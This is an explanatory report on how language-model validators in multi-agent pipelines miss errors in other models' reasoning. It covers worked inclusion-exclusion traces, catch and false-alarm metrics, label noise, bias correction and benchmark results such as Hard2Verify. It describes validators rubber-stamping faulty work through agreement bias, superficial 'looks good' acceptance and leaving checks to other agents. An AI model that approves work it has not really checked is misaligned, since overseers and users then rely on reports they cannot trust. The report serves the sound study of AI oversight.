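# Why LLM validators in multi-agent pipelines approve flawed reasoning

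## What a validator does and what it means to miss an error

A multi-agent pipeline is software that splits a task among several language models, or among several calls to one model with different instructions. In the simplest version, one model, the solver, writes an answer and a trace, which is the step-by-step reasoning behind it. A second model, the validator, reads this work and accepts or rejects it. Accepted work goes to the user or the next agent, and rejected work usually goes back to the solver for another try.

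Checking one model with another has spread well beyond research. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm GWI, which found that UK business leaders use one AI to fact-check another and that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. A second model helps only if it rejects bad work, and validators often accept work that contains a false step.

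Papers also call the validator a verifier, judge, critic, reviewer or monitor, and they use these terms inconsistently. *SAFE* (2026) uses "judge" for a model that scores finished output and "verifier" for one that checks each intermediate step. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, complain that "verification" now covers everything from self-critique to formal proof. For a real check, they say, the verdict has to come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and the controlling program has to enforce it. Each checker should also inspect one level of the task, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose, and the system should abstain after a limited number of retries. A solver that rereads its own answer and may ignore what it finds fails the first two conditions.

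Afoud and Wu also separate gates from judges. A gate is ordinary program logic, such as a compiler or a test runner. It gives the same verdict every time, but it lets through any fault its rule does not cover. A judge is a model call used for questions that no gate can answer. The validators in this report are judges, and they have authority because the program enforces their verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are reliable. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, gates produced eight of the nine corrections, though the pilot had only 47 runs over five questions.

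The first model validators were specially trained. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems, counting a training solution as correct if its final answer was correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) instead collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and a model trained on them picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers.

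### Common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a reviewer checks the solver's work. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for competition math. The solver proposes a solution, and the verifier accepts it or asks for another round. *ActuBench* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes actuarial test questions. One model drafts each question and a separate model checks it. If the question fails, the drafter gets one chance to repair it, and the checker reviews the new version.

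In a debate among peers, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, so each one is both solver and validator. Under the main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026), each model must verify its previous answer against those of its peers and note the one agreement or disagreement that most affects correctness. A separate judge is used only when the final vote is tied. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems by who takes part, how they interact and how they reach agreement. How they reach agreement matters a good deal for catching errors, since under a plain majority vote no agent can block a wrong answer alone. Other designs make one agent responsible for challenging answers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a prover commits to an answer, and the verifier only challenges weak or unsupported claims and then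 returns a verdict.

A supervisor over workers splits the task, hands out the pieces and collects the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement centralized. The supervisor is a validator by position, because everything passes through it, but it also has to plan and merge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one such team, in which a lead agent and 999 helpers produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so its correctness rested on a gate rather than on the lead's judgment.

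A panel of judges has several validators read the same work, then combines their verdicts by a rule such as majority vote. It adds protection only to the extent that its members miss different errors.

### One question, two faulty traces

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. The 16 multiples of 6 are in both groups, so adding 50 and 33 counts them twice. The answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

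Trace A forgets the overlap. It adds 50 and 33 and gets 83.

Trace B subtracts the overlap but gets the counts wrong. It rounds 100/3 up to 34 and 100/6 up to 17, then computes 50 + 34 − 17 = 67. The 34th multiple of 3 and the 17th multiple of 6 are both 102, which is outside the range. Trace B therefore counts 102 once and subtracts it once, so the two errors cancel.

A validator that compares answers, whether with an answer key or with its own solution, catches Trace A and passes Trace B. Traces like B occur in practice. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had human annotators look for wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. The annotators found at least one in 14.0% of such solutions from the best earlier system and in 3.4% of those from the team's own best training recipe. These figures don't give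 a current rate, because they come from 2022 models on grade-school problems and the annotators often disagreed.

The first false step is the earliest step in a trace that is untrue or does not follow. In Trace A, both counts are right, and the first false step is the conclusion that 83 numbers qualify. In Trace B, it is the claim that there are 34 multiples of 3. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that gives incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The error in Trace B meets only the first of these conditions, because the solver can reach 67 without undoing it.

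It makes sense to stop at the first false step because later steps can be hard to label. The last line of Trace B, 50 + 34 − 17 = 67, has correct arithmetic but two false inputs, so two careful annotators could mark it differently. Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions only up to the first incorrect step, and they point out that judging a solution without an answer to check against amounts to finding its first mistake.

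### Three ways to accept a false step

If a validator accepts Trace B, something could have gone wrong in three different ways, and the verdict alone does not show which.

The validator may have accepted the reasoning it was given. Asked only how many multiples of 3 there are up to 100, the same model would answer 33, but after reading a fluent trace that puts the number at 34, it continues from 34. This is called agreement bias, a validator's tendency to endorse the work it reads more often than the work deserves. Designers of debate systems worry about a similar problem, premature consensus. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) assigns evaluation to an agent that produces no arguments of its own, citing earlier work for the claim that debaters without this separation typically agree too soon.

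The validator may also never have checked the step. It may have compared 67 with its own 67 and stopped there, or skimmed the trace and found that it looked like a solution. *ODAR* (2026) attributes 12% of its system's errors to superficial "looks good" acceptance, and its verification prompt makes the model restate the reasoning and validate each step before giving a judgment. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their trained verifiers relied on fairly coarse heuristics, because verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts earlier findings that strong models prompted as judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time. Those findings also show biases tied to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge wrote it, none of which bears on whether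 34 is the right count.

Training can encourage the omission. Feng and colleagues train the solver and verifier on a single reward based on whether the whole run succeeds. If success means a matching final answer, as it usually does in math, the verifier gets the same reward for approving Trace B as for approving a sound solution. In larger teams there is also diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines this mechanism.

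The remaining possibility is that the validator checked the work but failed to detect the fault. In that case, it divided 100 by 3, rounded up as the solver had, found no error, and approved the answer. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a software version of this, in which a flawed unit test mirrors the flawed assumption in the code it tests.

Only this last failure is a lack of ability. One way to test for it is to give the validator the step as a separate question, without the rest of the trace. If the model answers 33, it already has what it needs to reject Trace B, and the fault is more likely in what it read, the order in which it read it, or what its instructions required. Hiding the solver's reasoning might help a validator that goes along with that reasoning, and requiring a verdict on every step might help one that skips steps. Neither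 change will help much if the model answers 34. In that case, the validator needs to be replaced with a stronger model or given a tool that does the counting.

The distinction between inattention and inability is less clear in long traces. A model may count multiples correctly in isolation but lose track at step 40 of a proof, and which label fits is partly a matter of taste. The distinction is still useful, because someone who attributes every missed error to weak ability will keep buying larger models when a different prompt might have fixed the problem.

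### When later agents build on the step

Trace B does no harm if the user wants only the number, but it can cause errors when another agent uses its contents. Suppose the next task extends the range to 101. The correct answer is still 67, since 101 is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, but an agent that reuses the approved method and rounds every quotient up gets 51 + 34 − 17 = 68. An agent that reuses the count of 34 and tries to list the multiples of 3 will find only 33. Because the trace was already approved, both agents have less reason to look for the error in it.

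Afoud and Wu argue that in long tasks with many interdependent parts, one unchecked intermediate result contaminates everything downstream. Their pilot could not test this because the small model they used stalled before it produced any confident wrong answers. Kim and colleagues studied 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, and estimated from the agents' text how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor was 17.2 when agents worked separately and a final stage merely joined their outputs, and 4.4 when there was a central supervisor. The plain ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's was only about 1.1 to 1.3. A supervisor also does more than validate, so the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 cannot be attributed to validation alone.

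### Terms for scoring a validator

Scoring a validator starts with a set of items, some faulty and some correct. Whether an item counts as faulty depends on the standard used. Trace B is correct if only the final answer counts, but faulty if every step must be right.

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the validator rejects. A false acceptance is a faulty item that it accepts, so the false acceptance rate is one minus the catch rate. A false alarm is a correct item that it rejects. Rubber-stamping means accepting nearly everything, which raises few false alarms but catches almost no errors. Balanced accuracy accounts for both kinds of error by averaging the catch rate and the share of correct items accepted, so a validator that rubber-stamps scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

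Localization requires a validator to identify the faulty step, which is stricter than only detecting that an error exists. A validator that rejects Trace A on the ground that there are 34 multiples of 3 has caught a faulty item but failed to localize the error.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) contrasts it with a critic model, a language model that evaluates the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single step at 0.2 limits the solution's score to at most 0.2.

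Papers disagree on which outcome they call "positive". For Lightman and colleagues a positive label marks a correct step. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) the label 1 marks a step that contains an error, and the first positive label is therefore the first mistake. The standard names for the four outcomes swap accordingly:

| Outcome | Plain name | If "positive" means correct | If "positive" means faulty |
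|---|---|---|---|
| Validator rejects a faulty item | catch | true negative | true positive |
| Validator accepts a faulty item | false acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| Validator rejects a correct item | false alarm | false negative | false positive |
| Validator accepts a correct item | correct acceptance | true positive | true negative |

Some papers therefore call the catch rate the true negative rate, while others call it sensitivity or recall. A low "false positive rate" may mean that the validator approves few flawed solutions or that it rejects few correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues use "false positive" in a third sense, for training solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Trace B would be one of these, and its label is already wrong before any validator reads the work.

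## Measuring how often a validator accepts faulty work

Measuring a validator involves running it on correct and faulty items that people have labelled, with the labels hidden, and reporting its catch rate and false-alarm rate separately. Choosing and labelling the items well is harder than calculating the rates, and a poor choice at either stage can shift the measured catch rate by tens of percentage points.

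### Natural and planted errors

The most relevant test items are unedited outputs from the solver that the validator will check in use, but finding enough faulty ones takes a lot of human labeling. If 7.5% of the solver's outputs are faulty, people have to label about 4,000 of them to find 300 faulty ones. Estimates from fewer faulty items are less precise. For a true catch rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way with 300 faulty items, 10 points with 75, and nearly 20 points with 19.

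Planting errors takes less work than finding real ones, because a researcher can take a correct item and break it in a known place. But validators often catch planted errors more easily than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a scoring system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds that the system's model judges look for, it withheld 70–90% of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the text-to-SQL model had produced by itself. The 70–90% figure also overstates how well the system detects planted errors, since it withheld between a third and two-fifths of unaltered answers too. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), all the AI reviewers of scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted.

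Planted errors can also be made harder to catch. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than a comparison set of naturally occurring bugs. The comparison set had its own bias, because it contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed. Any collection built from user complaints or rejected work has the same problem.

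Training on planted errors sometimes transfers to genuine ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine hallucinations in a set of 1,161 peer reviews. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is often missing or unreliable when every known error is a planted one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) measures how many of 100 planted errors each system finds but doesn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would score very well. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts any finding that matches no planted error as a false alarm, even if the reviewer has correctly spotted a defect that was already there. Planted errors are useful for checking whether a validator can detect a particular kind of fault, but there is no good substitute for the solver's own mistakes when measuring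 how often faulty work gets through.

### Uncertain labels

Careful labelling takes a lot of time. The labels for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours. Mathematically trained annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, using the official solutions for reference, and reviewers went over the labels three times. The grading rule also affects how many misses a validator gets. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, so a validator that spots the first false step but approves the later steps that depend on it gets several misses. It would get none under the rule that Lightman and colleagues used, which stops at the first error.

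Labelling mistakes do the most damage when faults are rare. Suppose that 75 of 1,000 items are faulty, and that the labellers find all 75 but also mark 3% of the correct items as faulty. The 103 items labelled faulty would then include about 28 correct ones. A perfect validator would accept those 28, so its measured catch rate would be only 73%, and a validator with a true catch rate of 25% would appear to catch 19%. The opposite mistake, overlooking subtle faults, is harder to notice. It makes the measured catch rate too high because only the more obvious faults are counted.

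A second person should therefore recheck every item labeled faulty, ideally with a written description of the suspected fault. McAleese and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about critiques when they had such a description. Where people still disagree, it is better to report the rates with and without the disputed items than to force a label on them.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

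The table shows results for an example validator that accepts 96% of correct items and catches 25% of faulty ones. The validator checks the same 300 faulty items twice, once in a set of 4,000 items and once in a set of 1,000.

| | 7.5% faulty (4,000 items) | 30% faulty (1,000 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught | 75 | 75 |
| Faulty items accepted | 225 | 225 |
| Correct items accepted | 3,552 | 672 |
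| Correct items rejected | 148 | 28 |
| Accuracy of the validator | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 92.5% | 70.0% |
| Faulty share among accepted items | 6.0% | 25.1% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 34% | 73% |

When 7.5% of items are faulty, the validator is right 90.7% of the time, whereas accepting everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Its checking reduces the faulty share of accepted work only from 7.5% to about 6.0%. When 30% of items are faulty, the same validator's accuracy falls to 74.7%, but that is higher than the 70% from accepting everything, and the faulty share falls from 30% to about 25%. The validator is more accurate than accepting everything only when its catches outnumber its false alarms. At its catch and false-alarm rates, that happens once more than about 14% of items are faulty.

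Agreement with human judges has the same weakness, since it is accuracy measured against human verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) compared model judges with human judges on trivia answers, where the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly. Some model judges matched the human verdict on more than 90% of answers but gave a solver an overall score more than 10 points away from the score from human judges.

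### Balanced accuracy and balanced F1

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the catch rate and the share of correct items accepted. It doesn't depend on how many items are faulty, so the validator in the table gets 60.5% in both columns. Balanced F1 uses the harmonic mean of the same two rates, which is twice their product divided by their sum and falls closer to the lower rate. The same validator gets a balanced F1 of 39.7%, while one with both rates at 60.5% would get 60.5%. A validator that accepts everything gets zero because its catch rate is zero.

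Balanced F1 is sometimes confused with ordinary F1. If "positive" means faulty, ordinary F1 combines the catch rate with the share of rejections that are right, so it changes with the share of faulty items. Pandit and colleagues note that the "F1" in ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark for finding the first false step, is really balanced F1.

The choice of measure can decide which validator ranks higher. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and they argue this well for their purpose, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. The choice is less clear for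 a validator inside a pipeline. A caught 16 more violations than B but raised 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional catch. Accuracy treats a catch as worth one false alarm, while balanced accuracy, on this set, treats it as worth about 11. Whoever runs the pipeline may want a different weighting, and needs both the catch rate and the false alarm rate to apply it.

### Fourteen validators on programming feedback

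The figures of 96%, 25% and 7.5% come from an experiment in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and five of those sets took about 200 hours to label. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 were invalid because they gave an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written.

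Each validator received the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the solver's corrected version, with instructions to identify the student's mistakes, compare them with the fix, and write a short analysis of each comment before classifying it. Even so, most validators accepted over 96% of the valid comments and typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate of any model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 68.7%, well above the 60.5% of a validator that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones. If 7.5% of the comments were invalid, its plain accuracy would be about 81.5%, well below that validator's. It would reduce the invalid share of accepted comments to about 4.3%, but would reject roughly one valid comment in six.

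Another 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, mostly because the validator's output did not follow the required format or did not match the comment under review. Treating these verdicts as rejections raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and treating them as acceptances lowers both, so the results should report them separately.

Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias", which they define as a high rate of accepting valid work and a low rate of detecting invalid work. Deference, skimming and inability to recognize errors would all produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It also covers only one task, short comments on beginners' code, and its models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 25% figure can't be used to estimate how many errors a current model would catch in a mathematical trace.

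### Correcting a biased validator

Even a poor validator can help to estimate how often a solver is right, provided that someone knows how poor it is. Let g be the share of the solver's outputs that are valid, v⁺ the share of valid outputs that the validator accepts, and v⁻ its catch rate. Jain and colleagues write the chance that the validator accepts an output as

P(accepted) = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

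The first term is the share of outputs that are valid and accepted, and the second is the share that are faulty and accepted. If v⁺ is 0.96, v⁻ is 0.25, and the solver is right 70% of the time, the terms are 0.672 and 0.225, so the validator accepts 89.7% of the solver's work. Using that acceptance rate as a quality score would overstate the solver's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

To correct the score, people label a small set of outputs, which gives v⁺ and v⁻. The validator then runs on a large unlabelled set, which gives P(accepted), and the formula yields g:

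g = (P(accepted) + v⁻ − 1) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1)

In the example this is 0.147 / 0.21, or 70%. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges from the same equation. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is zero for a validator that guesses and one for a perfect validator. When it is small, the correction magnifies errors in the inputs. At 0.21, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes nearly five points in g.

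Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the labelled set. When they tried the correction on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, it removed most of the bias, but the intervals for a model's win rate were still 18 to 27 points wide. They also examine when the correction is better than using the same labels to judge the solver directly. If the validator's two rates are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half of the solver's outputs are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes met the condition for the correction to be better. A single validator with rates of 96% and 25% also falls far short of it.

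Jain and colleagues get around this by fitting all 14 validators at once. They search for the solver qualities and validator rates that best reproduce the full grid of acceptance rates while staying close to the values known from human labels. Without any labelled solvers, the largest error in estimated solver quality was 15.8 points. One labelled solver reduced it to that of their best voting rule, and five reduced it to 1.2 points. The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six human-labelled solvers had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that each solver matches the average of the other five would be off by only about 2.3 points on average.

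The correction fixes only the estimate of the solver's overall quality. It does not identify which accepted items are faulty, so a pipeline that passes them on is no safer than before.

It also assumes that the validator judges every solver's work equally well, so that v⁺ and v⁻ stay the same even if the share of faulty items changes. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that a catch rate could depend on the type of error or the solver that made it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on multiple-choice questions, with two small models as solvers. On biology questions, the validator Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of the correct solutions from Qwen 2.5 but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3. Gemma was the better solver by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction based on Qwen's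 labels put it 33 points behind. In math, the validator's rates for the two solvers looked much more alike, but correcting with Qwen's labels still turned a near-tie into a clear loss for Gemma.

Part of the biology gap may come from the labels. Fiedler removed the answer letter and asked the validator whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but scored its verdicts against the answer key. If the validator rejected a solution like Trace B, which has a correct answer but a false count, this scoring would have recorded a false alarm.

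A validator's measured error rate may no longer be accurate after the solver changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers that supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and concludes that a verifier's errors change as the solver improves. It recommends measuring a verifier on the solver's own outputs. In a working pipeline, this means labelling a new sample of outputs each time the solver changes.

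### High agreement and low detection in newer models

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, give more recent evidence that good agreement can hide poor detection. They studied pairs of sentences used to test grammar, where the benchmark labels one sentence in each pair as acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence labeled acceptable.

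Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the more natural sentence in each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Endorsing every benchmark label would have produced 94.5% agreement. The models caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose benchmark label people rejected, compared with 47% for a single human judge. The gap was much smaller on a larger set in Quebec French, where the models caught 38–46% and one person caught 50%.

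A different prompt, which had the models rate each sentence separately, raised the catch rate to 38–52% of the rejected English pairs but also produced more false alarms. Across the two languages, the models flagged 5.4–23.2% of the pairs whose label at least three-quarters of the people supported.

These catch rates are rough because the sample has only 19 pairs, and the planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive. Tang and Qu also stress that a rejected label is not necessarily wrong, because people may differ by dialect or find both sentences acceptable. Even a panel of five people caught only 44% of the rejected pairs when the remaining judges served as the standard. The task also gave the models no reasoning to check. They saw bare sentences and were told to go with their first impression and give no explanation. The low catch rates are therefore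 not evidence of how often the same models would miss a false step in an argument.

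## How many errors get through on math and reasoning benchmarks

Missed errors can be measured most clearly in math, because experts can usually determine whether a step is correct. To build a step-level benchmark, researchers divide solutions into numbered steps and have people label the steps. The validator doesn't see these labels. It either marks each step as correct or incorrect, or gives the number of the first incorrect step, answering −1 if it finds none.

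Early benchmarks of this kind used easy problems. In 2023 Tyen and colleagues released BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains a language model's solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. GPT-4, the best model they tested, gave the right verdict on about 53% of the solutions. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, covers math from grade-school exercises to olympiad problems and also requires a model to find only the first false step. By October 2025 a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had reached a balanced F1 of 78.3 on it.

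That score is weak evidence of how well a validator would check a strong solver's work. Pandit and colleagues point out that weak and mid-strength models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, and that only about a tenth of its problems are open-ended. The rest have a single final answer, so a validator that has memorized the answer from its training data can reject a wrong solution without reading the steps. Another benchmark, PRMBench, labels every step, but its errors are ones a language model inserted into correct solutions.

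### How Hard2Verify works

Pandit and colleagues designed Hard2Verify to avoid these weaknesses. They took 80 problems made public in 2024 or 2025 from ten sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions without web search or code, and every mistake in the solutions is the model's own. The researchers dropped malformed outputs and solutions made of a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions, 78.5% of them to open-ended questions.

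A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The 52 annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as wrong. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

The 29 validators were 23 general-purpose language models and six process reward models. Pandit and colleagues had each validator label every step of a solution, and counted the solution as rejected if the validator marked any step wrong. They also tested how often each validator identified the first wrong step. The language models did this in a separate request with its own prompt. The table gives results for eight validators as of October 2025, in percent.

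| Validator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Correct solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | First false step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0 | 27.6 | 95.2 | 35.4 | 19.6 |
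| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 97.6 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 97.6 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.6 | 78.0 | 28.0 |

GPT-5 did best overall, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. It rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions but correctly identified the first false step in only 99 of the 158. In the other 59, it named a different step or reported no error. A pipeline that sends rejected work back for repair would therefore often give the solver misleading feedback.

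Llama-3.3-70B's balanced F1 for finding the first false step in a solution was 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Its Hard2Verify score was low because it found that step in only 2 of the 158 faulty solutions, though it accepted 41 of the 42 correct ones. These scores alone don't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the drop, because Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions from stronger models, more proofs and stricter labels.

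Most of the weaker validators erred by accepting wrong steps. The 23 language models accepted 84% to 98% of correct steps but caught anywhere from 10% to 79% of wrong ones. Llama marked about 95% of all steps as correct, when 58% were. Only seven of the 29 validators caught more than half of the wrong steps, and six of those seven were OpenAI models. Models that were better at solving very hard problems generally ranked higher, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a validator may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions. The wording of the request and the time allowed for thinking also affect the scores.

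Process reward models can also reject many correct solutions, because one flagged step is enough to reject a whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only about a tenth of correct steps, but solutions have nine steps on average, so it rejected 44% of the fully correct ones. Its balanced F1 for identifying the first false step was 37.3, less than half its score on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues describe such scores as worse than random guessing, which they define as 50% on both correct and faulty solutions. That baseline is too high for this task, because picking one of nine steps at random will rarely find the first false one.

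If a pipeline used these validators to filter the 200 solutions, GPT-5, the best validator of 2025, would let through 36 correct and 10 faulty ones. Faulty solutions would make up 22% of the accepted work, compared with 79% before the check. The share would still be that high mainly because so many of the solutions it checked were wrong. Llama would let through 41 correct and 132 faulty ones, so 76% of the work it accepted would be faulty.

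### How inherited errors affect the rates

Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if its only fault is that it builds on an earlier mistake, and validators get the same rule in their instructions. Under this rule, three of the four steps in Trace B, the solution whose two errors cancel, would be wrong: the count of 34, the count of 17 and the final sum.

Each faulty solution has exactly one first wrong step, so 622 of the 780 wrong steps, or 80%, come after another wrong step. Some of these contain new mistakes, and others only carry over an earlier one. The step-level catch rate therefore mostly measures how often a validator catches wrong steps that follow an earlier error.

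Suppose a ten-step solution has a mistake in step 4 and every later step depends on it, so seven steps are wrong. A validator that flags only step 4 finds the original mistake but catches just one of the seven wrong steps, or 14%. A validator that approves step 4 and rejects steps 5 to 10 catches 86% of them but misses the original mistake. Both reject the solution, but the first would be more useful to a solver trying to fix it, despite its much lower score.

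The rule also gives more weight to long solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 36% of the solutions, but the published rates imply that its solutions contain about 51% of the wrong steps. Its mistakes were also the easiest to catch, so the overall catch rates are somewhat higher than they would be if every solver contributed equally.

None of this explains why the weak validators did so badly. Llama accepted 83.5% of the faulty solutions and GPT-4.1 accepted 79.7%, and whether a validator rejects a solution at all doesn't depend on how many later steps inherit the error. This test is also lenient, because a validator gets credit for flagging any step, even a correct one. The process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of faulty solutions, more than GPT-5 did, but it accepted only 18% of the correct ones.

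### Claims accepted without proof

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, caught 36.5% of wrong steps. When Pandit and colleagues read its verdicts, they found that it repeatedly accepted claims the solver had only partly justified.

In one solution to a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. An annotator wrote that the equality held at a single point and was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients need not match". The polynomials x and x², for example, are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning that the proof covered only one point.

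In another, Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem in a proof by cases for a problem from the 2024 shortlist. The theorem concerns how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The model wrote a number α as a whole number m plus a remainder β, but treated only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotators marked the step wrong because it ignored the case where m is even and β is below 1/3. They also wanted the proof to state which estimate it took from the theorem. Seed-OSS-36B approved this step too.

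In both cases, each line can look right because the error is something the solver left out. A validator that checks each line for false statements has nothing to find. To catch a missing case, it has to list the cases itself and compare its list with the proof.

The validators' prompt may not have made clear that they should check for gaps. The annotators had detailed rules, which required them to check that every assumption of a cited theorem held, that a phrase like "by a similar argument" covered the new case, and that no case was missing. The validators' prompt defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A true claim with no proof meets that definition but fails the annotators' standard. The annotators could also refer to the official solutions. Vague instructions may therefore explain some of the measured misses, but not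 the large differences between validators, since the language models all received the same prompt.

Omissions also make localization harder to score. If a proof leaves out a case, no single step contains the error, so the annotators by convention marked the conclusion as the wrong step. A validator that blamed the step where the proof divided the problem into cases would have identified the fault but named a different step from the annotators.

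### Which errors slip through

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an error hard to catch. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both solver and validator, on 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in verbal and scientific reasoning. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, so their catch rates cover only solutions with wrong final answers, and Trace B would count as correct.

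How often validators caught errors depended most on the strength of the solver. In math, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every validator.

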